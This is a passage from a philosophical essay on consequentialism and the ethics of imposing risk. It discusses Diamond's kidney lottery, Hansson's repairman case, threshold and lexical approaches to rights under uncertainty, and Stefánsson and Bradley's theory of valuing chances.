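The economist Peter Diamond had attacked the premise of expected utility for society in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, present his objection with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can toss a coin or simply give the kidney to one of them. If the patients are Ann and Bob, these are the results:

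| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Most people think tossing the coin is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the two options are equally good. If the kidney adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it, tossing the coin adds an expected 0.5 for each patient, and giving the kidney to Ann adds 1 for her and nothing for Bob, so the total is 1 either way.

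The conflict arises even without adding up people's welfare. By impartiality, it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, so the two options lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. Expected utility theory, applied to society, then implies that the options themselves are equally good. Anyone who thinks tossing the coin is better must believe that Bob's chance of a kidney still matters when he loses the toss.

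Harsanyi's defenders often reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome, so losing a coin toss differs from never having had a chance. Others accept Diamond's judgment, give up expected utility for society, and value each person's prospects before combining them across people. Some of them also give up expected utility for individuals, so that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half the value of a kidney. Each of these replies has drawbacks, but Diamond's example at least shows that assuming expected utility for society excludes a view about fairness that many people hold, so the assumption isn't a neutral requirement of consistency.

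### Which premise Hansson must reject

Hansson's repairman case is close to Diamond's. In the version from his encyclopedia entry, either one person faces a 0.9 risk of death or a hundred people each face a 0.01 risk. Suppose that exactly one of the hundred will die, chosen by lot. If impartiality makes one person's death as bad as another's, then under expected utility for society the lottery is as bad as the certain death of a named person, and therefore worse than a 0.9 chance of that death. Anyone who accepts that premise about impartiality but would still choose the lottery to spare the one person must reject expected utility for society.

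The wish to take special care over disasters conflicts with a different premise, ex ante Pareto. Expected utility alone allows fifty deaths to be more than fifty times as bad as one, but Harsanyi's sum of individual utilities doesn't if each death reduces it by the same amount. Suppose that in one case a coin toss decides which of two people dies, and in a second case it decides whether both die or neither does. Each person has a 0.5 chance of death in both cases, so ex ante Pareto ranks the cases equally. Someone who especially wants to avoid multiple deaths will prefer the first case, and so must reject ex ante Pareto. McCarthy uses a similar example from Roger Myerson to show that people who value equality must reject it too, though they prefer the second case because both people share the same fate.

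The complaint about the Swedish factory may challenge one of Harsanyi's premises, depending on what is wrong with the factory. If the problem is that its neighbours are already badly off, Harsanyi's sum can give their losses extra weight, as it does on the square-root scale. If the problem is the unequal outcome itself, the complaint counts against ex ante Pareto. If the problem is that the neighbours never had a chance of being among the winners, the complaint resembles Bob's when the hospital simply gives Ann the kidney, and it counts against expected utility for society.

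Consent and intention raise a difficulty earlier, because McCarthy sets rights and responsibilities aside before he introduces the theorem, and Hansson thinks these are central to the ethics of risk. If the two brick-throwers' acts are equally good prospects for everyone concerned, including the person below, ex ante Pareto implies that neither prospect is worse overall. Hansson could deny this, or argue that being somebody's target is itself bad for the person below.

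He could also accept Harsanyi's theorem as an account of which prospects are better and still deny that people may always bring about the better one. This would fit his proposed right not to be exposed to risk, since a right can forbid even the act with the best prospect. But he would then be objecting to the consequentialist's view of what people may do, and would have given up his claim that consequentialists cannot value prospects.

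## Writing consent, rights and agency into the value of outcomes

A consequentialist need not accept that the permitted act can differ from the one with the better prospect. If a right forbids an act, she can rank outcomes in which someone violates that right as worse. Hansson concedes that outcomes can include rights violations and intentions. Describing outcomes this way systematically is called consequentializing. It restates a theory that has rights or duties as a ranking of outcomes, so that an act is permissible exactly when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

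The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the method with the view that people must keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. A consequentialist can rank outcomes in which a person breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't, then tell her to bring about the highest-ranked outcome she can, so that she does the same things for a different reason. This works because an outcome here includes everything that would be true if she acted, not only what her act would cause.

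### From a death to a death by my act

Suppose a factory owner could save money by releasing fumes that might kill the man next door, who has refused to accept the risk. A utilitarian would describe the worst outcome simply as the man's death. We can bring in consent by describing it as a death from a risk he refused, and ranking it below a death from a risk he accepted. So far the ranking is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone uses the same one and a death from a refused risk is equally bad whoever causes it.

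An agent-neutral ranking can require one violation to prevent several. Suppose releasing her fumes would let the owner stop two other owners from each putting an unwilling neighbour at the same risk. On such a ranking, two such deaths are worse than one, so she ought to go ahead. Anyone who thinks the man has a right against her will disagree. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point with promises. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Treating broken promises as worse doesn't help, because it makes Bert's and Carl's worse in the same proportion as Abe's.

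The usual remedy, which goes back to Amartya Sen, is to make the ranking relative to the person acting. The owner ranks "killed by my act" below "killed by somebody else's act". If she counts the first as five times as bad, releasing her fumes adds five units of badness and prevents only two, so she should not do it. She would still have to do it if that would stop six other owners from releasing theirs. The ranking may also need to be relative to time, with "killed by my act" replaced by "killed by what I do now". Otherwise she would have to expose one neighbour today to keep herself from exposing six next week.

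Agency also matters when people put themselves at risk. Suppose a stranger faces a 0.01 chance of death, and a rescuer can remove it by taking on a 0.02 chance of her own death. Minimising expected deaths would forbid the rescue, though most people would permit it. Self/other utilitarianism permits it by ranking acts in two ways, by what is best overall and by what is best for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. The rescue is worse overall but better for others, so the rescuer may go ahead. She may not shift the 0.02 chance onto a third person, because that would be worse on both rankings. This captures part of the distinction between running a risk and imposing one, a distinction that Hansson argues standard risk analysis ignores.

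### How much a refused risk weighs

Suppose an outcome in which nobody dies has a value of 0, a death from an accepted risk has a value of −1, and a death from a refused risk has a value of −3. A 0.01 chance of death then has an expected value of −0.01 if the person accepted the risk and −0.03 if he refused it. Expected value multiplies values by probabilities, so making a death three times as bad also makes the risk of that death three times as bad. A refused risk of 0.01 is therefore as bad as an accepted risk of 0.03.

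We can apply these values to Hansson's choice between a 0.9 risk of death for one repairman and a 0.01 risk for each of a hundred neighbours. The table gives the expected loss for each option, and the smaller loss is better.

| Who has agreed to the risk | Expose the repairman | Expose the hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Only the repairman | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
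| Only the hundred | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Everyone | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The weighting spares the repairman only when the hundred have agreed and he has not. If nobody has agreed, he must still go in, because the same factor multiplies both sides of the comparison. Writing consent into outcomes therefore addresses Hansson's objection about consent, but not his objection to imposing a very high risk on one person.

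The weighting can also conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose a woman has accepted a 0.02 risk of death from her sister's workshop and refused a 0.01 risk from a stranger's, and one of the two workshops must open. The weighted expected loss is 0.02 for the sister's workshop and 0.03 for the stranger's, so the sister's ranks higher. But if death is equally bad for the woman either way, the stranger's workshop gives her the better prospect, and nobody else's prospects differ. The consequentialist must either give up ex ante Pareto or claim that dying from a refused risk is worse for her. It may be somewhat worse, but it is hard to believe that it is three times as bad.

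### Two skiers and a threshold

Many defenders of rights would reject a factor of three, or any other finite factor, because they think some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. These absolutists face Nozick's question of how small a chance of violating a right still counts. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that a ban on every such chance would rule out far more than driving, since nearly any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. If the ban covered only acts that are certain to violate a right, it would rule out almost nothing. The remaining option is to forbid an act whenever the probability that it violates a right exceeds some threshold *t*.

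The choice of threshold still looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asks how a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise could be entirely acceptable and a 28 percent chance strictly forbidden. He tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle that we should reject an option if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one.

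In his example, someone with tickets to a game may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If there is a 50 percent chance that he promised, helping gives him an even chance of the best outcome, a kept promise, while going to the game gives him none. Helping is also as likely as going to the game to lead to something at least as good as enjoying the game without breaking a promise, so helping dominates. If the chance is only 40 percent, going to the game gives him a 60 percent chance of an outcome at least that good and helping only 40 percent, so neither option dominates. This is a reason to set the threshold at one half, but in the simplest cases dominance alone would not rule out a 40 percent chance of killing an innocent person.

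Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different objection in 2006, with a case called Two Skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a separate group of ten people. A bystander can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Her moral theory requires her to kill someone who is deliberately threatening others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is doing so innocently. She doesn't know whether either skier realises the danger.

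Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and each skier independently has an 8 percent chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent, so the bystander may not shoot both.

She could insist on judging each shot separately. But then a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet would be forbidden to fire, while one who needed two bullets would be allowed to kill them both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making points out. Adding up the risks of successive acts is no better, as Huemer shows with criminal trials. A jury might normally convict if it is 95 percent sure of guilt. But if it had already convicted somebody with a 4 percent chance of innocence, it might need to be 99 percent sure the next time, even though the evidence against the new defendant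 was no weaker. And if the whole court system had to stay below one threshold, the combined risk from millions of careful verdicts would exceed it.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by applying them person by person. Their reply applies to theories that base the constraint on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 8 percent chance of being wrongly killed, but no one person faces the combined 15 percent chance. The bystander may therefore shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

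This fits Hansson's repairman case well. The repairman faces a 90 percent risk and each of the hundred neighbours only 1 percent, so a person-by-person threshold of 10 percent protects him, no matter how many neighbours there are. But Huemer objects to applying the threshold to each person separately. He imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10 percent, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of living in the chosen one.

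The original difficulty can also return for a single person, if two separate acts each expose him to a risk just below the threshold. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, adds that the reply depends on whom duties are owed to. The risks stay separate if the bystander owes a duty to each named skier, but they combine again if she owes it to whoever turns out to be innocent. The reply also requires that groups have no rights of their own. Lee-Stronach defends absolutism against the general charge that such theories fail under risk, and he treats Hansson's mixture appraisal problem as one version of that charge. He argues that the problem comes from how people model these theories, and that it won't disappear if absolutists revise their views about whose rights matter.

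### Putting rights first

An absolutist could instead treat violations as infinitely bad. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes roughly this treatment of an absolute ban on lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But an infinite value multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient. The chance of death is 20 percent for one drug, 1 percent for another and almost zero for the third. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected value, and the doctor may give any of them.

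Lexical priority avoids this by using two numbers in a fixed order, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). To compare two acts, we take the expected value of each number separately and use the second only if the first are equal. The three drugs now have first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and almost 0, so the doctor must give the safest. The ranking also respects absolute priority when outcomes are certain, since it counts one death as worse than any number of headaches.

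The difficulty is that any difference in the first number, however small, decides which option ranks higher. Suppose a drive to the pharmacy for headache pills has a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody. The drive's first number is very slightly negative, while staying at home scores 0. So nobody may make the drive, even to cure a million headaches.

Martin Smith, building on Lee-Stronach, investigates a repair that ignores risks below some very low level, such as one in 5 million. The drive then counts as if it could not kill anyone. But the result can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If ten pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, the chance of giving a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and we may ignore them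 all. We could do the same if nine million of the pills were poisoned, as long as we counted all the harmless pills together.

Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, raises the same problem for a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn. A dangerous change in the weather may be too likely to ignore, but she could divide it into smaller and smaller changes in wind and temperature until each one fell below the probability limit. Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. He argues that this keeps the framework stable. Two equally likely dangers can then count differently, which a consequentialist would have to justify morally.

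Huemer himself advises giving up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of that violation can have a weight of *p* × *W*, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Earlier, a finite weight of this kind made a refused risk count three times as much as an accepted one.

### Capping the benefits

Capping the total value of benefits can preserve an absolute ban under certainty without using infinity or a second number. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making, the value of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Certain killing is then wrong however many lives it saves. But a 10 percent chance of killing has an expected value of −100, so any smaller risk can be justified by saving enough people.

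One formula with this ceiling makes saving *n* lives worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10). Saving ten people is worth 50, saving ninety is worth 90 and saving 990 is worth 99. Saving ten people can therefore justify a risk of just under 5 percent of killing an innocent person, and saving ninety can justify a risk of just under 9 percent. The formula permits everyday driving, which a lexical ranking does not, and the permitted risk rises smoothly with the benefit instead of jumping at a threshold.

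The problem can still arise with the skiers. Suppose each avalanche threatens ninety people and each skier again has an 8 percent chance of being innocent. A single shot has a benefit of 90 and an expected disvalue of 80, so it is permissible. Shooting both saves 180 people, but this is worth only about 95, and the expected disvalue is 160. The bystander may again take either shot but not both. Lee-Stronach reports that he and Lazar concluded that the method can solve the absolutist's problem if there is a principled way to decide whether to evaluate single acts or whole sequences.

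Capping also makes a decision-maker extremely cautious near the ceiling. Suppose a health authority can save 990 people for certain, chosen by lot from a million, or take a 98 percent chance of saving the whole million. Under the same formula, the first option is worth 99 and the second about 98, so the authority should save the 990. This violates ex ante Pareto, because the gamble would raise every person's chance of survival from about one in a thousand to 98 percent. If the badness of deaths has a similar limit, the formula leads to recklessness, and a 98 percent chance of a million deaths ranks as better than 990 deaths for certain.

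### Copying verdicts and explaining them

Even if a ranking of outcomes matches everything a rights theory forbids and permits, it may not explain why. Anyone can make such a ranking by placing the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of its forbidden alternatives, but they must already know which acts are permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing notes that a Kantian could do the reverse and restate utilitarianism as a Kantian theory, by assuming that acts show respect for humanity exactly when they maximize pleasure.

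How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ranking, and at least two uses don't require it to explain anything. Some philosophers use it only to show that the two kinds of theory are one theory in different notations, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Lazar, who rejects consequentialism, has used it to apply decision theory to rights and duties. In *Duty and Doubt*, he treats a utility as a measure of how strongly reasons support an act, and allows some of those reasons to apply only to a particular person.

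A consequentialist who wants to answer Hansson needs more, because she holds that outcomes make acts right or wrong. She has an independent reason to rank refused deaths lower, since people's control over their own lives plausibly has value. It is harder to explain why a death is worse from the owner's point of view because the owner caused it. Defenders appeal to each person's special responsibility for what she does, and compare it with a parent's reasonable preference for her own child's safety. Muñoz argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2020) that such moves undercut the theory's appeal. In his view, that appeal comes from a way of thinking about action that collapses the distinction between killing and letting die, and the new ranking restores it.

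Choosing values that match verdicts about certain outcomes also doesn't settle which risks are acceptable. If benefits are capped at 100, killing for certain is always wrong, whether its value is −200, −1,000 or −10,000. But the largest risks of killing that benefits could justify are then just under 50, 10 and 1 percent, respectively. An absolutist could accept any of these values, and her view that killing for certain is always wrong gives her no reason to prefer one. To choose, she must first judge how much risk is acceptable, which she was supposed to work out from the ranking.

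In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Tenenbaum thinks defenders of rights should not multiply values by probabilities at all. He imagines a driver taking food to famine victims who can arrive in time only by crossing farmland where children may be playing, hidden from view. The driver is permitted to cross during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, but not during their holidays. Tenenbaum agrees that the probability of hitting a child matters, but denies that it matters by discounting the badness of killing a child for certain. On his view, duties apply to intentional acts, and a person who doesn't know what she will bring about is choosing between different acts than someone who does know. Lazar replies that if we can reach a verdict by changing how probabilities count, we can also reach it by changing the utilities. A defender of rights can therefore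 multiply utilities by probabilities, though this doesn't show that the resulting utilities measure how good outcomes are.

Suppose, finally, that the factory owner releases her fumes, creating a 0.01 chance that the man next door will die, and he never falls ill. Her act had an expected value of −0.03, but the outcome has a value of 0, the same as if she had released harmless steam. All the adjustments so far apply to a death, making it three times as bad because the man refused the risk or worse still because she caused it, so they don't change the value of an outcome in which he lives. Lazar does think that some violations are worse when the agent knew they were likely, as when a soldier kills someone who was probably innocent, but this applies only when a violation occurs.

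A defender of rights may say that the owner wronged the man by disregarding his safety, even though the man was unharmed. Standard expected utility theory cannot count this wrong if the outcome is described only as the man surviving, because the value of an outcome cannot depend on how likely the other outcomes were. To count it, a consequentialist would have to treat the man's exposure to risk as something bad that happened.

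## Counting a chance of harm as part of the outcome

If the man next door never falls ill, a consequentialist can regret only that he might have died. The usual view in decision theory is that a danger no longer matters once it has passed without doing harm, so there is nothing to regret. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, question this view with the case of a driver who gets home and finds that one wheel was so loose it could have come off on the motorway. They think a rational person may regard that risk as bad even though there was no accident, and they offer a decision theory that allows for this. A consequentialist could use it to answer Hansson's claim that the moral implications of risk-taking do not belong to any outcome.

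### Caring about chances

In their theory, a complete outcome includes both ordinary facts, such as whether the wheel came off, and chances, meaning the objective probabilities of those facts. "He lives, after a 0.01 chance of death" and "he lives, after no chance of death" are therefore different outcomes, and a person may prefer one to the other.

Stefánsson and Bradley give two examples of people who care about chances in this way. An experienced mountaineer doesn't want to die or be injured, but sees little point in a climb with no danger of either. A son has no use for a watch his father is giving away, but is outraged when his father plans to give it to his sibling, and satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead. Both value a chance of something they don't want, so the chance can't matter to them only because it makes a result they want more likely.

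Stefánsson and Bradley answer the objection that the climber really wants excitement and pride. They argue that an equally exciting simulated climb would be worth much less to her, and that she is proud because she already thinks real dangers are worth facing. The son's chance of getting the watch is part of what it means for his father to treat him fairly.

They claim only that a person can rationally value chances for their own sake. To answer Hansson, a consequentialist must also make the moral claim that an outcome is worse if somebody was in danger along the way.

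### Three principles and a theorem

They call the usual view Chance Neutrality. On this view, once we know whether something happened, its earlier chance makes no difference to how desirable things are. Learning that you have a fatal disease is then no worse if the disease strikes only one person in a billion. Rarity might still matter as evidence, for instance that nobody has developed a treatment. In a stricter version, they therefore apply the principle only once all the ordinary facts are known.

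According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows that an event has a 0.1 chance should believe to degree 0.1 that it will happen, unless she has better information, such as a reliable report of the result. Linearity is the claim that a prospect with known chances is worth exactly its expected value.

Stefánsson and Bradley prove that Chance Neutrality and the Principal Principle together imply Linearity. We can follow the proof with the loose wheel, supposing that it had a 0.1 chance of causing an accident. They build on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of facing this chance is an average over the ways things could go, weighted by the driver's degrees of belief:

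V(0.1 chance of accident) = P(accident) × V(accident after a 0.1 chance) + P(no accident) × V(no accident after a 0.1 chance)

The Principal Principle sets the two degrees of belief at 0.1 and 0.9. Chance Neutrality lets us delete "after a 0.1 chance" from both values. If an accident has a value of −100 and a safe journey 0, the total is −10, as Linearity requires. But suppose the driver gives a safe journey after a 0.1 chance of an accident a value of −5. The total is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−5) = −14.5. She still uses expected utility, because she averages values by her degrees of belief, but she also counts the chance of an accident as bad in itself.

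The theorem also implies that if rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, it cannot require Chance Neutrality. Stefánsson and Bradley defend the Principal Principle by describing someone who knows that one free lottery has a 0.3 chance of paying $100 and another a 0.2 chance, but who believes to degree 0.2 that the first will pay and to degree 0.3 that the second will. She would choose the lottery with the smaller chance, which is plainly irrational if she cares only about the money.

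Their case against Linearity begins with two patients who are dying of the same cancer. Some moral theories imply that treating both is exactly twice as good as treating one. On those theories, Linearity implies that treating one for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of treating both and a 50% chance of treating neither. Many people disagree, some because they don't want to risk treating nobody and others because the gamble gives each patient a chance. A defender of Linearity can answer that we don't know whether treating both is exactly twice as good until we have considered such gambles.

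Stefánsson and Bradley therefore rely more on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which avoids this difficulty. Under Linearity, a person can turn down a favourable bet only because extra dollars are worth less to her than those she already has. Suppose that, however rich she is, she refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. The 11th dollar she could gain must then be worth at most 10/11 as much as the 10th she could lose. The same step applies at higher levels of wealth, so the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39 percent, as much as that 10th dollar. The value of further dollars falls so fast that she must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning an infinite amount.

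Perhaps few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but Stefánsson and Bradley see nothing irrational in someone who does so and still accepts the large one. Their theory allows for such a person because she can dislike the risk itself. This is a good reason to think that Chance Neutrality is optional, but it is no reason to think that chances matter morally or to give them any particular weight.

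### How people dislike risk

In *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019), Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a dislike of risk is a desire about how chances are distributed, which differs from finding extra goods less valuable. A professional gambler who doesn't mind risk might still refuse to swap his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none, because a second or third copy would be almost worthless to him. A nervous person might refuse the same swap because she hates to gamble. A theory that can represent both refusals only by a falling value of extra copies cannot distinguish the two people.

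Paul Weirich also treats risk as something people care about. In *Risk as a Consequence* (2016), he counts any event the agent cares about as a relevant consequence of an act, though some ways of evaluating acts use only some of these consequences. An act's risk can be one of them, in which case expected utility needs no separate adjustment for risk. He distinguishes the chance of a bad event from the volatility of an act's possible results, and thinks rationality leaves people more freedom in their attitudes to volatility.

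Stefánsson and Bradley allow a person's attitude to a risk to depend on which outcome follows, but Weirich does not. For example, a climber might value the danger after a successful climb but not after a fall. In *Attitudes toward risk are complicated*, Cohen, Maril, Bleicher and colleagues (2022) looked for such attitudes in two experiments. They told participants the probability of winning an item and asked how much they wanted to win it. They did not ask directly how participants would feel about having had a particular chance and then winning, because that question presupposes the attitude the experiments were meant to detect.

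If chances were neutral, winning should add less value when it was already likely. Winning a prize worth 10 adds 9 to the value of a 0.1 chance of it, but only 1 to the value of a 0.9 chance. Participants instead desired the win more when its probability was high. Some might have misread the question and rated the gamble instead of the prize, so the researchers repeated the analysis without three people whose answers differed extremely between the two conditions. The effect remained statistically significant in both experiments, although people who misread the question but whose answers differed less would be harder to detect.

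Cohen and colleagues think their results support describing outcomes more finely rather than adding a separate attitude to risk. The results suggest that people violate Chance Neutrality. But the participants were thinking about prizes for themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how bad it is to expose somebody else to a chance of death.

### What could have happened to Bob

In Diamond's kidney case, tossing a coin and simply giving the kidney to Ann seemed equally good because one patient gets it either way. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) defends a form of modal consequentialism, on which the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened instead. If Ann wins the toss on heads, Bob would have received the kidney on tails, whereas he has no chance of getting it if the hospital simply gives it to Ann.

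Suppose giving a patient the kidney adds 1 to the value of an outcome, and the outcome is better by another 0.2 if the patient who missed out could have won it. Tossing a coin is then worth 1.2 whether it lands heads or tails, while giving the kidney to Ann without a toss is worth 1. Because the toss is better however the coin lands, anyone who prefers it can still accept expected utility for society. This preference is also consistent with impartiality, since Ann winning the toss is as good as Bob winning it.

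A defender of this view must specify which possibilities count. Bob would also have received the kidney if the hospital had picked him, but that doesn't console him in the way a fair toss might. One way to exclude that possibility is to count only those with a real chance of coming true. In their later work on fairness, Bradley and Stefánsson compared different combinations of a social planner's attitudes to risk and inequality with individuals' attitudes to risk. They found few combinations that could plausibly accommodate the preference for a toss, and judged that a theory of utility sensitive to chances did best.

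### The price of sparing the repairman

The gas leak is a harder test, because sparing the repairman leads to many more expected deaths. If the badness of exposure were proportional to the risk, it would change nothing here, just as the weighting for refused risks changed nothing when nobody had agreed. To make a difference, its badness must grow faster than the risk. Suppose exposure to a risk *p* is as bad as *k* × *p*² deaths, in addition to any death that follows, where we can choose *k*.

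Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* supports the principle that, if two people are alike in other morally relevant ways, it is better to improve the survival chance of the one more likely to die. This formula fits that principle. Cutting one person's risk of death from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the badness of exposure by 0.17*k*. Cutting another's from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it by only 0.03*k*, though each cut prevents a tenth of an expected death. The table applies the formula to both versions of Hansson's case.

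| People at risk if the repairman stays out | Total badness if he goes in | Total badness if he stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, each with a 0.001 risk | 0.9 + 0.81*k* | 10 + 0.01*k* |
| 100 people, each with a 0.01 risk | 0.9 + 0.81*k* | 1 + 0.01*k* |

In the gas leak, sparing him is better only if 0.81*k* − 0.01*k* is greater than 10 − 0.9, so *k* must exceed about 11.4. His exposure would then be as bad as 9.2 deaths even if he walked out unhurt. It is hard to believe that a survivor's brush with death could be that bad. In the version with a hundred people, *k* need only exceed 0.125, which makes his exposure about as bad as a tenth of a death. Valuing chances therefore gives a plausible reason to spare him when doing so adds a tenth of an expected death, but not when it adds 9.1.

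The formula also counts the factory owner's treatment of the man next door as bad, but almost negligibly so. With *k* at 0.125, exposing him to a 0.01 risk is as bad as one 80,000th of a death. We could add a fixed amount of badness for every exposure, however small the risk, but in the gas leak that amount would count once for the repairman and 10,000 times for the neighbours, which would strengthen the case for sending him in. Hansson objects both to very high risks for one person and to small risks that people never accepted. A consequentialist who counts exposure as worse to meet one objection can easily make the other harder to meet.

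### Can redescription rescue anything?

Adding facts to outcomes can make almost any choice look consistent. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, illustrate this with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the medium piece of cake when the host offers small, medium and large pieces, but the small piece when the host offers only small and medium. She seems to prefer medium to small in the first case and small to medium in the second. If we call the pieces "largest" and "second largest", the conflict disappears. But a consistency axiom then has no options to compare in the required way, so it is satisfied only because it doesn't apply.

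Baccelli and Mongin call this logical triviality. They also complain that theorists add a feature such as regret to one outcome but forget it in others, and neglect existing theories of that feature. Philosophers have tried to limit redescription with rules. John Broome's rule is to distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Such a rule offers little help against Hansson, because the dispute is about whether exposure to risk justifies a preference.

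Stefánsson and Bradley accept that unlimited redescription would make decision theory empty. They defend their approach on the grounds that it adds one kind of fact, objective probabilities, to every outcome. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) examined Bradley's use of redescription. In a later paper, Mongin and Baccelli found that one application, to choices with unknown probabilities, comes close to meeting their standards. Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to them, would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utilities, though he allows that this may be impractical for regret.

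A fixed formula for exposure is a constraint of this kind, and people can reject its implications. With *k* at 11.4, one named person's certain death has a badness of 1 + 11.4 = 12.4. If ten people chosen by lot from a thousand will die, each of the thousand has a 0.01 risk, and the total badness is 10 + 1.14 = 11.14. The formula therefore favours letting the ten die rather than the one. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must choose a smaller *k*, and can then no longer use the formula to spare the repairman in the gas leak. The charge of emptiness therefore succeeds only against a theorist who may add whatever he needs in each case, rather than keeping the same *k* throughout.

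### Chances and beliefs

A more serious difficulty is that a reckless person may create no objective chance of harm. Suppose someone throws a brick from a roof without looking, unaware that the street below is sealed off and nobody could be there. The objective chance of injury is zero, so Stefánsson and Bradley's theory gives a consequentialist no chance of injury to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the usual reasons for a duty not to risk harming people also seem to apply when the probabilities are based on the agent's beliefs or evidence.

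Conversely, a person can expose others to an objective chance of death without being reckless. A careful driver's car, for example, may have a wheel with a flaw that no inspection could find. If only objective chances count, her drive leads to a worse outcome than the brick-thrower's act.

A consequentialist can count the thrower's state of mind as part of the outcome, and say that it is bad when somebody acts believing she might kill a passer-by. But the badness would then come from her disregard for others, since nobody was in objective danger. This badness would need its own weight, which the formula for exposure doesn't supply. Stefánsson and Bradley reject Linearity only for objective chances and still average values by degrees of belief, so their argument doesn't directly show how to value a prospect differently because of what the agent believed.

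Objective chances also change over time. A passer-by may have a 0.01 chance of injury when the brick leaves the thrower's hand and no chance once it has landed beside him. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that, strictly, a statement about chances must specify a time. The natural time to use when judging an act is the moment of acting, but a risk may begin long afterwards, as when a builder's mistake becomes dangerous only in an earthquake.

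### Whether exposure harms anyone

Even where the chance is objective, it isn't obvious that exposure is bad for the person exposed. Someone who breathes the factory's fumes may never learn of the risk and so never fear it, and if he stays healthy, he has lost nothing that he would notice. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, has denied this.

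John Oberdiek instead asks why imposing a risk is wrong. Sebok (2013) explains in *Are Risks Wrong?* that Oberdiek regards it as prima facie wrong and tests his view on pure "risking", where any moral significance must come from imposing the risk and not from the harm. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk closes off safe options and so limits a person's autonomy. This would give the man next door a complaint even if he never fell ill. But an option can be closed to someone who would never have taken it, so critics can still ask how much that person has lost.

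A consequentialist might say that exposure makes an outcome worse without being bad for anyone, but this view again conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Suppose a patient in constant pain can have an operation with a 0.1 chance of killing her, and relief from the pain would be as good for her as removing a 0.12 risk of death. If exposure is not bad for her, the operation improves her prospects by the equivalent of 0.02 deaths, and nobody else is affected. But with *k* at 11.4, her exposure makes the outcome worse by 0.114, so the operation is worse overall. A smaller *k* makes such conflicts rarer but doesn't remove them.

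Counting the exposure as bad for the person exposed would remove the conflict, but she may sincerely not mind the danger. The consequentialist could instead count exposure only when the person has refused it. This would count what one person does to another without consent, as Hansson wanted, and the size of the chance alone would no longer determine how bad the exposure is.

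## Valuing each person's prospects before adding them up

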